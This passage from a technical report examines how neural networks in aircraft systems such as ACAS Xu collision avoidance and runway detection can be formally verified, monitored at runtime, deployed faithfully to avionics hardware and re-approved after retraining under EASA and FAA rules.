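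The test conditions were also narrow. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) analysed the hazards of a planned flight test in which a neural network would fly one aircraft in formation with another. A human pilot would fly to the test range and back, and the team would plan every scenario and simulate it beforehand. According to the paper, this is only part of what an operational system would need. An airliner has to cope with whatever weather and traffic it meets, including combinations nobody has rehearsed.

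Civil developers could still use this arrangement, in which a fixed, well-tested layer protects an aircraft while engineers change the software above it. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a newer kind of protection on the X-62A over five flights, and it worked even when the pilot tried to exceed the limits. But Gray says that after a safety trip things "still look like they're going bad initially" before they improve. A fighter at high altitude has time to recover, but an airliner whose runway detector fails just before touchdown may not.

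## Proofs about neural networks and architectures that contain their errors

Simulations and flight tests can cover only a finite number of inputs, and a network may fail on an input between them. A mathematical proof can cover every input in a region. Where engineers cannot get a proof, they can sometimes design the rest of the system so that a wrong answer from the network does no harm.

### What it means to prove something about a network

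A frozen network is a fixed formula, so mathematicians can prove statements about it. Each statement combines a condition on the inputs with a condition on the output. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, give an example for the horizontal part of ACAS Xu, which either reports "clear of conflict" or advises a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system must report "clear of conflict" in every encounter where the other aircraft, or intruder:

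- is between 8,500 and 62,000 feet away
- lies within 0.01 radians (0.6°) of directly behind
- has a heading within 0.06 radians (3.4°) of the aircraft's own
- flies no faster than the aircraft does.

A verification tool searches for a counterexample, in this case an encounter that meets all four conditions but gets a different advisory. If the tool shows that none exists, the property holds for all the infinitely many distances, angles and speeds in the region. If it finds one, the engineers can investigate that exact encounter.

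A proof about a neural network is only as useful as the property it proves. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked ACAS Xu networks against ten properties. Boniol and colleagues later checked the same properties on the five original tables, which define the right advisories, and found that four failed in at least one table. A network that copied the tables perfectly would fail those four too. Someone has to decide whether the property or the table is wrong, which is a question of validation that no proof tool can settle.

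### Exact solving and over-approximation

Most of the networks in this research use a simple kind of neuron called a ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If we fix which case applies to each neuron, the network reduces to linear equations, which are easy to solve. But an ACAS Xu network has six layers of 50 neurons, so there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 10⁹⁰, which is too many to check one by one.

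Katz and colleagues built Reluplex, a solver that splits a neuron into its two cases only when necessary. They chose ACAS Xu partly because 45 small networks, totaling under 3 MB, could replace a table of more than 2 GB. The other reason was that the 1.5 million simulated encounters used in earlier certification work could not rule out faults between the tested points. Reluplex gives exact answers, but the computation it needs grows exponentially with the size of the network. According to Boniol and colleagues, its developers checked the ten properties on only a few of the 45 networks.

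Over-approximation is faster. The tool encloses the inputs in a simple shape, such as a box, then calculates, layer by layer, a shape guaranteed to contain every value the network can produce from them. If every point in the final shape satisfies the property, the tool has proved it. If not, the result is "unknown", because the shape may include outputs the network never produces.

Suppose a tiny network has one input *x* between −1 and 1. Its two neurons compute max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*), and its output is their sum, which never exceeds 1. A tool that uses boxes bounds each neuron separately between 0 and 1, so its upper bound for the sum is 2, and it cannot prove that the output stays below 1.5. If the tool handles positive and negative *x* separately, one neuron is always zero in each case, and it gets the correct limit of 1 both times. Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) explain in *Uncovering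 the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* that most of the lost precision comes from neurons like these, whose inputs can be positive or negative within the region.

DeepPoly, a widely used over-approximating tool, replaces boxes with tighter shapes. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues (2021) used it in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* to check whether networks agreed with the ACAS Xu table in 304,000 small regions. DeepPoly took about 15 minutes per network. The exact solvers Reluplex and Planet then needed 48 to 63 hours for the regions DeepPoly had left undecided. These were mostly regions where ACAS Xu orders an avoiding turn.

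Other tools calculate every output a network can reach and represent these outputs as shapes called star sets. On the ACAS Xu networks, an exact version was on average 19 times faster than Reluplex and an approximate version 118 times faster. Christensen and colleagues note in their study of Safety Nets that a later comparison of tools for collision avoidance found none that was both complete, meaning it always reaches an answer, and able to handle large networks.

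### The size of network that tools can handle

Most exact tools now combine the two methods in a procedure called branch and bound. They over-approximate first and, if the result is inconclusive, split the inputs or a neuron into two cases and try again. This still takes exponential time in the worst case, but in practice choosing the splits well avoids most of that time.

Researchers compare the tools in a competition whose seventh edition took place in Lisbon in 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisers run every tool on the same cloud hardware. Speeds differ a lot. For one group of problems, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the fastest tools usually found a counterexample in about six seconds and others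 took 12 to 17 seconds, while some have no recorded time.

Das and colleagues ran 750,000 queries on each of several networks that classify small images, the largest with 8,448 neurons. Each query tested whether the answer would stay the same however a chosen set of pixels changed. The approximate tools took 4 to 12 milliseconds per query on one graphics processor. The share of queries they proved depended heavily on the network's training. On a normally trained network that classified small colour photographs, a box-based tool proved 13% and a more precise one 54%. On a network trained to make such proofs easier, they proved 99% and 98%. A team that wants proofs in every cycle should therefore consider ease of proof when choosing a training method.

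*Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong et al., 2025) divides a network so that one large proof becomes several smaller ones, each of which may assume what another has to guarantee. On seven networks and 140 properties, the method verified nearly seven times as many problems as the best existing tools.

This is enough for ACAS Xu, whose networks have 300 neurons each, but not for a runway detector. Detection networks such as the YOLOv2 in the Munich sign classifier are far larger, and nobody can write "contains a runway" as a condition on pixels. Proofs about photographs therefore cover only small changes to particular images.

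### From single answers to whole encounters

Even a complete set of proofs about the individual ACAS Xu networks would not show that aircraft stay apart. The system issues a new advisory every second, the aircraft moves in response, and the last advisory helps determine which of the 45 networks gives the next. A left turn and a right turn might each be reasonable alone but dangerous in succession. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) notes that no one had proved that the networks prevent collisions from every starting position, and tries to prove this by analysing the networks and the aircraft's motion together.

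In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer extend such proofs to unlimited time. They use results from control theory to define an envelope of actions that keep the system safe, then prove that the network's actions stay inside it. Keeping these steps separate should suit short development cycles, because retraining the network affects only the second step.

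These proofs treat numbers as exact, but an aircraft's computer rounds them. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, 2025) includes small errors in sensing, computation and the movement of the controls in the proof. An applicant would need a proof that includes such errors, because a proof about the network on paper may not hold for the program on the aircraft.

### Reusing a proof after retraining

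A branch-and-bound proof produces a tree recording which cases the tool split and which it could settle. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) start the proof for a new network from the old network's tree. Their tool, IVAN, removes splits that achieved little and favours those that worked well. It still checks every remaining case on the new network, so the new proof is as sound as one started from scratch, and the similarity between the networks affects only the speed.

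For changes to the last layer alone, Ugare and colleagues calculate how much the old tree can tolerate. Suppose the property requires a weighted sum of the outputs, with weights *C*, to stay above zero, and the old proof shows that it is at least *L*. Let *η* be the greatest length of the list of values entering the last layer, treated as a vector. The old cases are still enough if the size *δ* of the change satisfies

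*δ* ≤ *L* / (‖*C*‖ × *η*)

because such a change can move the sum by at most ‖*C*‖ × *δ* × *η*, which is no more than the margin *L*. A property that the old network satisfied comfortably therefore survives larger changes than one it barely satisfied.

In the main tests, the new networks were copies of the old ones with less precise weights. IVAN was on average 2.4 times faster than starting the proof again for image classifiers and 3.8 times faster for ACAS Xu. In the best case, the proof took 1.7 seconds instead of 75.5. Ugare and colleagues also changed every weight at random to see when the method stops working. In the table below, a figure under 1 means reuse made the proof slower.

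| Network | Speed-up at 2% change | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, fully connected | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Small photographs, convolutional | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| Small photographs, wider network | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| Small photographs, deeper network | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

Ugare and colleagues say that fine-tuning, or continuing to train an existing network, usually changes the network less overall than their 2% test did. If so, a team that fine-tunes its detector on snowy runways might benefit, but Ugare and colleagues did not test networks retrained on new data. A team that starts again from random weights would probably gain nothing, because the tree refers to individual neurons, and a given neuron may have a completely different role in the new network.

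*Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) presents a tool that performs as well as IVAN when a property holds and clearly better when it fails. This is useful after retraining, when developers most want to know quickly whether they have broken something.

Some recent methods reuse work across several queries about one unchanged network. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a method that stores combinations of neuron states already ruled out, and reports speed-ups of up to 1.9 times. Das and colleagues studied a method that stores regions in the network's intermediate layers that have already been proved safe. The existing version ran up to 1.91 times faster on some networks but up to 14% slower on others, where few new queries fell inside the stored regions. Their own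 tool first checks a sample of 200 queries and skips the method if it looks unlikely to help.

These savings are useful but modest. The full proof for ACAS Xu is often quick without them, and a threefold speed-up makes little difference for a runway detector that is thousands of times too large for such a proof.

### How an input passes through a Safety Net

Instead of proving selected properties of an ACAS X network, engineers can pair it with a lookup table that gives the right answer for every input on which the network errs. This combination is called a Safety Net. Boniol and colleagues compared five of the uncorrected ACAS Xu networks with the original tables and found agreement in 92% to 99% of states where no action is needed, but in only 57% to 70% of states that require a turn. Some of the disagreement may come from differences between versions of the tables, since the networks date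 from an early prototype.

Christensen and colleagues built Safety Nets for HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source versions of the horizontal and vertical systems. HCAS has 40 networks, one for each combination of eight times to the closest point of approach and five previous advisories. VCAS has nine, one for each previous advisory. Suppose an intruder is 5,200 feet away at a bearing of 31°, the aircraft will be closest in 12 seconds, and the last advisory was "clear of conflict". HCAS handles this as follows:

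1. It rounds the time to 10 seconds and selects the network and the exception table for that time and that previous advisory.
2. It rounds the other values to the nearest point on a fixed grid. Here the distance becomes 5,000 feet and the bearing 27°. The intruder's heading is rounded in the same way.
3. A check module looks for this grid point in the exception table. If it is there, the system issues the stored advisory and ignores the network.
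4. If it is not there, the network calculates a score for each of the five advisories and the system issues the one with the highest score.

To build the exception table, the engineers run the trained network on every grid point, compare each answer with the original table, and store every point where the two disagree. The combined system must therefore give the right advisory at every grid point, however good or bad the network is.

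The group trained and tested the network on the same data. That would normally be a serious mistake, but this network only has to memorise a known list. The test covers the whole list, so there are no new inputs on which the network could do worse.

### The 2021 design and the 2026 study

Damour and colleagues introduced Safety Nets for the horizontal part of ACAS Xu. They divided the inputs into boxes between neighbouring table entries and used DeepPoly and the exact solvers to find every box where the network might give an advisory that the table would not. The system uses the table instead of the network for those boxes. This guarantee covers all the continuous values inside each box.

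Proving it for the whole system would have required checking about 36.8 billion boxes. The group therefore fixed the speeds of both aircraft and set the time until loss of vertical separation to zero, which left the 304,000 boxes mentioned above. The networks made up most of the resulting systems. Christensen and colleagues give the systems' sizes as about 122 and 218 MB, including less than 0.2 MB of stored table entries.

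The DLR study covers all the times and both systems, but it checks grid points instead of boxes. Of the network designs the group tried, those with three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 neurons worked best. Training the networks to pick the best advisory instead of reproducing every advisory's score cut the number of exceptions at least tenfold.

| | Horizontal (HCAS) | Vertical (VCAS) |
|---|---|---|
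| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Hidden layers in each | 3 of 100 neurons | 5 of 100 neurons |
| Grid points per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Points handled by the network | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Exceptions in total | about 7,500 | about 814,000 |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the exception tables | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the 4 GiB or more needed by a version of ACAS X that uses only tables. Both would fit in the memory of a current flight-management computer. The researchers estimate that a more compact format would shrink the vertical system to about 20 MiB.

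The comparison with the 4 GiB table is too favourable because that table belongs to a much larger system. HCAS has only 2.15 million grid points, so a plain list with one byte per advisory would take about 2.1 MiB, less than half the size of its Safety Net. The same list for VCAS would take about 35 MiB, less than a sixth of the size of its Safety Net. The study shows a way to make a network's answers correct, but does not yet show that it saves memory.

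Binary decision diagrams may be a better way to compress the real tables. They reach each answer through a chain of yes-or-no questions and store repeated parts of the chain only once. Boniol and colleagues converted five official ACAS Xu tables into these diagrams, shrinking each from 944 MB to between 1.8 and 2.8 MB while keeping exactly the same advisory in each of nearly 90 million states. The diagrams work for only one intruder because they drop the scores behind each advisory, which ACAS Xu needs to avoid several aircraft at once. The DLR networks also learn just the best advisory, so they probably have the same limitation. For one intruder, there seems to be little reason to choose a neural network over an exact diagram this small.

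### Why a retrained network needs only a new sweep

Christensen and colleagues point out that every network design in their study leads to a correct system, and that a worse network only makes the exception table larger. They apply this to different designs, but the same reasoning covers retraining. The old exception table can't be reused because the new network may have corrected some mistakes and made others. The team has to run the new network on every grid point, build a new table, and then check that the result fits in memory and responds in time.

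The vertical Safety Net takes about 46 microseconds per point on a desktop processor, so checking all 36.5 million points one after another would take less than half an hour. Training the vertical networks took 269 hours. The team can also repeat the sweep as often as it likes without making the results less reliable, because the sweep covers every input the network can receive.

The team still has to run the sweep on the version of the network that will fly, in case the conversion has changed any outputs. It also has to verify the check module and the search program, but these are conventional software and do not change when the network does.

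The sweep also avoids the need for the generalisation bounds EASA requires, since there are no unseen grid points to generalise to. Christensen and colleagues think it meets EASA's objective for these bounds and several other objectives in Issue 02. The proposed Issue 03 splits the objective into an estimate made beforehand and a check made afterwards, and the sweep satisfies only the check.

The earlier designers also developed an assurance case for certification, with about 120 elements. It includes simulations that compare the Safety Net with the original table in operation, in case agreement with the table is not enough. Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022), in *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, developed the argument into patterns for the future industry standard.

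### Where the guarantee ends

Real encounters rarely fall on a grid point. The HCAS grid has a bearing every 9°, so rounding can shift an intruder's bearing by up to 4.5°. At a distance of 5,000 feet, that moves the intruder nearly 400 feet sideways, close to the 500 feet that defines a near mid-air collision. The Safety Net gives the right advisory for the rounded position, which may differ from the right advisory for the true one. Christensen and colleagues say the original systems interpolate between neighbouring grid points to reduce this problem, though Boniol and colleagues describe ACAS Xu as using the nearest point. The 2021 method of checking whole boxes gives a stronger guarantee, but the DLR group leaves it for future work.

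The approach also needs a complete table of correct answers, so it cannot be used for a runway detector. If the table contains a mistake, the Safety Net reproduces it. A revised ACAS X table would therefore still need the usual simulations and flight tests before anyone checked a network against it.

Size is the other obstacle. HCAS assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second, while the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds up to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that one part of the full ACAS Xu would have 1.2 billion states instead of 53,792, and one part of ACAS Xa would have 130 million instead of four million. If the vertical networks were still wrong at 2.23% of the points, their exception tables would grow about 32-fold, to roughly 7 GiB in the present format. The sweep would remain feasible, because even 48 billion horizontal points would take about eleven days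 on one processor at the present speed, and a team could divide the work among many processors.

### Runtime assurance for tasks without a table

A Safety Net works because its designers know in advance exactly where the network is wrong. For most tasks they do not, so the system has to detect problems while it is operating. This approach is called runtime assurance, and ASTM International's standard practice F3269 describes how to use it for aircraft functions too complex for conventional assurance.

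A landing system might steer using a learned component that detects the runway in camera images. A monitor checks the aircraft's position and movements against fixed safety limits. When the aircraft gets too close to a limit, a switch disconnects the learned component and gives control to a backup, such as a conventional autopilot that abandons the landing and climbs away. Engineers develop the monitor, switch and backup with the rigour that the whole function requires. Because safety depends on these three parts, the evidence for the learned component can be weaker.

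This suggests that developers could retrain the detector as often as they liked without repeating the safety argument. The X-62A team worked much like this, changing its agents within hours while the aircraft's safety trips stayed the same. The claim is true if the trusted parts keep the aircraft safe whatever the learned component does, but in many designs they only protect it from mistakes the engineers expected.

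A retrained detector can make fewer dangerous mistakes and still leave the system less safe if the monitor misses a larger share of them. Suppose the old detector makes one dangerous mistake in 1,000 flight hours and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of these mistakes. One mistake then goes undetected every million hours, well within the limit for level C. The retrained detector makes half as many mistakes, but they are subtler. It places the runway slightly to one side instead of in a field, and the monitor misses one in 20. One mistake then goes undetected every 40,000 hours, which is more often than level C allows.

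An independent sensor would help, because a satellite-based position shows when the network has misplaced the runway, however plausible the image looks. But if that position is accurate enough to catch every dangerous error, the aircraft hardly needs the camera. Without such a sensor, the monitor can only check the network using the network's inputs and outputs. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) studies this approach for a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway, using measures such as the network's uncertainty and whether the image is unfamiliar. Both measures can miss an error when the network is confident and the image is ordinary.

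A monitor also raises false alarms, which interrupt flights that were going well. If this happens once in 1,000 approaches, a fleet of 100 aircraft with four landings each a day makes an unnecessary climb every two or three days. If a new detector guides aircraft slightly closer to the monitor's limits and the rate rises to one in 100, there are four a day. Each climb uses fuel, adds to the work of the crew and controllers, and relies on the backup. Pilots who see too many false alarms may switch the system off. Developers could widen the limits to prevent this, but they would then be changing the trusted monitor to suit the learned detector.

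The backup may take over too late to work. On a normal approach at 140 knots, an airliner descends about 12 feet per second. If the monitor waits two seconds to confirm a fault and the aircraft sinks another 50 feet before it starts to climb, the fault has to appear at least 75 feet above the ground. A shorter wait would lower that height but cause more false alarms.

Retraining the detector can use up this margin even if the monitor's limits stay the same. Suppose the runway is 150 feet wide, the monitor acts when the aircraft is 50 feet from the centreline, and the backup takes three seconds to stop the drift. If the old detector's errors caused a drift of 5 feet per second, the aircraft would end up 65 feet from the centreline, still over the runway. If the new detector's errors appear suddenly and cause a drift of 20 feet per second, it would end up 110 feet away, over the grass. Engineers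 should therefore base the limits on the fastest drift the aircraft can physically produce, or have conventional software restrict how sharply the detector can make it turn.

The team can test whether the trusted parts are independent of the learned one by replacing the detector with a program that gives the worst outputs it can find. Adaptive stress testing could do this in a simulator. If the monitor and backup still keep the aircraft safe, the team has good evidence that they will do so with a retrained detector, and it mainly needs to recheck how often the new version triggers a handover. If the search finds a sequence of outputs that defeats them, safety depends partly on the detector not producing that sequence, and the team has to show that each new version won't produce it.

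## Re-verifying and approving a changed model

A retrained model starts as a file on the training computer. Before an aircraft can use it, engineers have to turn it into a program that runs on board, work out which of the old evidence no longer applies, replace that evidence, and get the change approved.

### From the training computer to the aircraft

Engineers usually export a finished network to a neutral file format, generate code from it, and compile the code for the aircraft's processor. Each step can slightly change the network's outputs, because computers round numbers and the order of the calculations affects the rounding. A network may perform millions of additions that are rounded this way. For example, if a computer keeps only three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds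 to 101.

Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, distinguish four levels of detail in the description of a model:

1. The mathematics gives the formulas, with exact numbers.
2. The number format determines how precise each number is and what happens if a result is too large. An 8-bit integer, for example, cannot go above 127.
3. The order of operations covers every addition and multiplication, and the approximations used for functions such as exponentials.
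4. The execution level covers the processor's instructions. Some processors can multiply and add in one instruction, which rounds the result once instead of twice.

Two versions that match at the fourth level give identical outputs. To guarantee this, engineers might have to reconstruct the internal code of the training software, which changes regularly. The group, from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, therefore proposes a weaker requirement called semantics preservation. If the trained model meets its error limits on the test data, the version on the aircraft must meet them too.

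To achieve this, engineers reserve part of the permitted error for the conversion. If *f* is the true value, *f*₁ the trained model's output and *f*₂ the output on the aircraft, then

|*f*₂ − *f*| ≤ |*f*₁ − *f*| + |*f*₂ − *f*₁|

One of the group's examples is a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. Its average error was 0.053 on a normalised scale, against a limit of 0.07. The aircraft version therefore meets the limit if none of its outputs differs from the trained model's by more than 0.017. The group calculated this margin for eight measures of error, took the smallest, 0.008, and compared the versions on 4,288 samples.

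| Number format | Largest difference from the trained model | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on an avionics processor | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | Yes |
| 16-bit floating point with a shorter mantissa (bfloat16) | 0.02 | No |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | Yes |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | No |

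The 0.008 margin comes from R², the share of the variation in weight that the model explains. Its formula seems too generous because it assumes that the rounding differences are unrelated to the model's own errors. In the worst case, where the differences are always in the same direction as those errors, the margin would be only about 0.003. The ordinary 16-bit floating-point version would then be borderline, but the 32-bit version would still pass easily.

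Comparing the two versions is useful in short cycles because it needs no labels. A team can run both on as many unlabelled inputs as it likes without learning anything about the right answers, so the comparison doesn't make the test set less reliable for later use. It still covers only a sample of possible inputs, and Valot and colleagues suggest that later research could prove what the largest possible difference is.

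Under Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, EASA expects applicants to set the permitted differences in advance and probably to use formal methods to show that conversion preserved the model's properties. An applicant who verifies all those properties on the aircraft's computer does not have to separately analyze how that computer differs from the training computer.

### The helicopter weight estimator

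Helicopters have no sensor that measures their weight, so operators estimate it cautiously by adding up the empty weight, crew, fuel and payload. A more accurate estimate could improve terrain warnings and help operators decide when to retire mechanical parts. In *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator*, Valot, Mechouche and colleagues (2026) took a later version of the network from its requirements to tests on avionics hardware, assuming that it would need level C.

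The network estimates take-off weight from 14 quantities, such as speed, altitude and engine power, each sampled 25 times at half-second intervals. It is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a sequence step by step and carries information from one step to the next. The engineers tested it on 2,110 samples.

| Measure | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, as a share of maximum take-off weight | below 3% | 1.9% |
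| R² | above 80% | 84.9% |
| Upper limit of the average error, with 99% confidence | below 3.15% | below 2% |
| Lower limit of R², with 99% confidence | above 76% | above 82.8% |

For a helicopter with a maximum take-off weight of six tonnes, 1.9% is about 115 kilograms. These requirements limit the average error but not the error on any single flight. If the estimator reports a weight that is far too low, a terrain-warning system could overestimate how steeply the helicopter can climb. In the 2025 study, the earlier network's largest error was ten times its average error, and an exact conversion would preserve that error too.

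The system allows 1 millisecond for each estimate. Valot and colleagues timed the network on two avionics processors, a 900 MHz NXP T1042 and a 300 MHz Texas Instruments TMS570, and concluded that speed was not a concern. They measured typical running times, but a certification project would also have to calculate the longest possible time, including delays caused by other programs on the same chip.

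This time the group required identical outputs, and got them in eight of nine combinations of processor, compiler and number format. In the ninth, the compiler had used the combined multiply-and-add instruction, and a stricter compiler setting solved the problem. The engineers had also replaced the network's exponential functions with a rule that sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. This probably made exact replication easier, since different computers may approximate exponentials differently.

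The design also allows for retraining. The engineers keep the network's parameters in a data file, separate from the code, and limit how large the parameters can be. They then use over-approximation to show that no calculation in the network will exceed the range of its number format. After retraining, the team only has to check that the new file is intact and its parameters are within the limits, and the evidence for the code remains valid.

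Dmitriev and colleagues rejected a separate data file because developers would have to verify all the behaviour its contents could produce. The size limits do not remove that objection, because they show that the code will run properly with any permitted parameters, but not that its answers will be right. For example, a file of zeros would be within the limits, but the estimator would report the same weight on every flight. The team therefore has to repeat the accuracy tests for every new file.

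### Hardware for larger networks

A vision network may need several processor cores or a special chip. Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026), in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures*, extended a tool that generates certifiable code for neural networks so that it can divide the work among several cores. They used timing analysis and experiments to check that the running time stays predictable.

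Another option is an accelerator, a chip designed for the multiplications that take up most of a network's running time. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues, 2025) describes a new compiler for one such design. The original compiler transformed the network so many times that it was difficult to trace the result back to the network it started from. The new one saves the output of each step for inspection. The team has run it on LeNet-5, a small image network, in a simulator.

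This accelerator stores inputs and weights as 8-bit integers, sums their products in 32 bits, and then truncates the results. Truncation could change a runway detector's outputs much more than rounding changed those of the 32-bit weight estimator. If it does, EASA's rule on optimisations applies, and the team has to verify the truncated model as part of the learning process.

### Why a small change in data can affect every answer

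Under DO-178C, developers who modify approved software must do a change impact analysis. They trace the edited code's links to requirements, data, control flow and timing, then repeat the verification for everything the change affects. A new compiler or processor can also require new tests, even if the source code hasn't changed.

Retraining a model can affect every answer, and fitting a straight line shows why. Suppose the training examples give outputs of 0, 1 and 2 for inputs of 0, 1 and 2. The line *y* = *x* fits all three exactly. Now add a fourth example, with an output of 1 for an input of 3. The line with the smallest squared error becomes

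*y* = 0.4 + 0.4*x*

For the first three inputs, the changed model gives 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. All three answers are wrong, although the model got these inputs right before and nobody changed those examples.

The line has only two parameters, so every example affects every answer. A neural network has many more and can often adapt to new examples with less effect on the old ones. But its answers still depend on shared parameters, and training reduces the total error without protecting answers that were already right. Some answers can change even if the team retrains on the same data, because training usually starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order.

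### Counting negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose two versions of a runway detector give these results on 10,000 test images:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,850 | 50 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 |

Both versions are 99% accurate, but half of the new version's errors are on images that the old version handled correctly. These errors make the negative flip rate 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%. The new error rate equals the old one, plus the negative flip rate, minus the rate at which the new version corrects old mistakes, so average accuracy shows only the net result.

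How the flips are distributed also matters. Fifty flips scattered across hundreds of airports might do little harm, but if all 50 come from approaches to one airport with the sun low ahead, crews landing there in the evening may lose a system that worked before the update. The team should therefore count flips separately for each condition in the ODD, and for whole approaches as well as single images.

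The detector also reports where the runway is, so the team has to decide how large a position error counts as wrong. If the error grows from 5 to 20 metres, the new version has still found the runway, but the reported position may no longer be accurate enough for landing. For comparison, the team can retrain the old model on its original data with different random numbers. If this also causes about 50 flips, the new data may not be the cause.

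Counting flips requires relatively few labels because a flip can occur only on images where the two versions disagree. As with ease.ml/ci, people have to label only those images.

Developers can reduce flips by giving extra weight in training to examples that the old model got right. This may make it harder for the new model to improve elsewhere, and some flips will probably remain. In conventional software, a test that used to pass and now fails usually means somebody has introduced a fault. A team that rejected every neural network update with such a failure might never release one. Teams therefore need to decide before testing how many flips they will accept in each condition, with stricter limits where a mistake is more dangerous.

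### Adding night landings to a runway detector

Suppose a team uses night images to retrain a level C runway detector that works by day. The camera, network structure and number format stay the same. The team could sort its evidence as follows.

| Evidence | What the team does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews and coverage tests of the code that runs the network | Keeps it | The code is unchanged and the new parameters are within verified limits |
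| Daytime images and their labels | Keeps them | The camera and the daytime labelling rules are unchanged |
| Qualification of the test tools | Keeps it | The team uses the same versions for the same purpose |
| Comparison of the trained and aircraft versions | Reruns it | New parameters can produce different rounding |
| Daytime accuracy and negative flips | Reruns the tests | Any daytime answer may have changed |
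| Failures saved from earlier searches | Reruns them, with variations | Old faults may have returned |
| Proofs about small changes to images | Reruns them, reusing old proofs where possible | The proofs apply to the old parameters |
| Tests of the runtime monitor | Reruns them | The new detector may make mistakes that are harder to catch |
| ConOps, OD and ODD | Argues them afresh | Night landings are a new use |
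| Hazard analysis | Argues it afresh | The crew may notice fewer errors in the dark |
| Completeness of the night images | Argues it afresh | The runway appears mainly as lights instead of painted markings |
| The monitor's limits at night | Argues them afresh | A lit road may look like a runway |

The hazard analysis could stop the project. A pilot who can see the runway by day will often notice if the detector has marked a taxiway instead, but on a dark night the pilot has less to compare the detector's output with. If the safety engineers reclassify this error from major to hazardous, the detector will need assurance level B, and EASA does not yet accept learned components at that level.

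Automatic tests can also produce results that a person has to judge. Suppose daytime accuracy on the 10,000 images rises from 99% to 99.2%. The new version has corrected 50 old errors and made 30 new ones, of which 25 are in low sun. The safety engineers have to decide whether the overall improvement justifies the new low-sun errors. If not, the developers can retrain the model with more low-sun images or remove low sun from the ODD, in which case airlines could no longer use the model in low sun as they can now.

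A third option is to keep the old network for daytime and use the new one only at night. The daytime results remain valid because the daytime network has not changed. The aircraft would need memory for both networks, and engineers would have to verify the conventional software that switches between them. They would also have to test the system carefully at dusk, because the two networks may give different outputs for the same runway at the switch.

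The team would have to redo much less of its argument if it had retrained the detector only to correct a daytime weakness. People would mainly have to review the added images and the negative flips. Ideally, most rounds of an agile process would be like this.

### Assurance cases that change with the model

An assurance case can help the team track what each change affects. Its main claim might be that the detector is acceptably safe on approaches within its ODD. Narrower claims support this one, for example that the detector misses the runway on at most one in 10,000 daytime approaches. Evidence such as a test report supports each narrower claim.

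If every test report records the versions of the model, the data and the test program, software can find the claims that a change affects. When version 8 of the detector replaces version 7, the software marks the claim about missed runways as unsupported. It then reruns the test, attaches the new report, and marks the claim as supported if the result is within the limit.

EASA already expects applicants to keep most of the records this would need. They have to put the collected data, the datasets for the frozen model, and the tools that transformed the data under configuration management. They must also be able to reproduce earlier results and retrieve old versions.

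The reasoning that connects the claims is difficult to check automatically. A program can confirm that 0.9 misses in 10,000 is below the limit of one in 10,000, but it cannot detect that engineers chose that limit assuming the pilot could see the runway. Engineers should write such assumptions as separate claims and link them to the conditions in the ODD, so that adding night to the ODD reopens the claim about what the pilot can see.

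Frequent updates may also make reviewers careless. After 20 versions in which the software marked every claim as supported, they may stop reading the argument. The team could reduce this risk by giving an independent reviewer a short list of the claims and assumptions that changed, instead of the entire case.

### Minor and major changes

In the European Union, Part 21 of the regulation on initial airworthiness sets the rules for changing an approved design. A change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability, operation or any other characteristic that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. The FAA uses nearly the same test in its own Part 21.

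The classification determines how closely the authority is involved. EASA normally approves major changes, while a company with the right design approval can classify changes and approve minor ones itself. The FAA can likewise accept a method that lets a company approve minor changes before submitting the supporting data. For a major change, the applicant must submit this data and show that the changed design meets the requirements.

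Under EASA's classification guidance, a change to level A or B code is major unless it only varies a parameter within an already verified range. A change to level C code is major if it is deep, such as re-engineering the software for a new processor.

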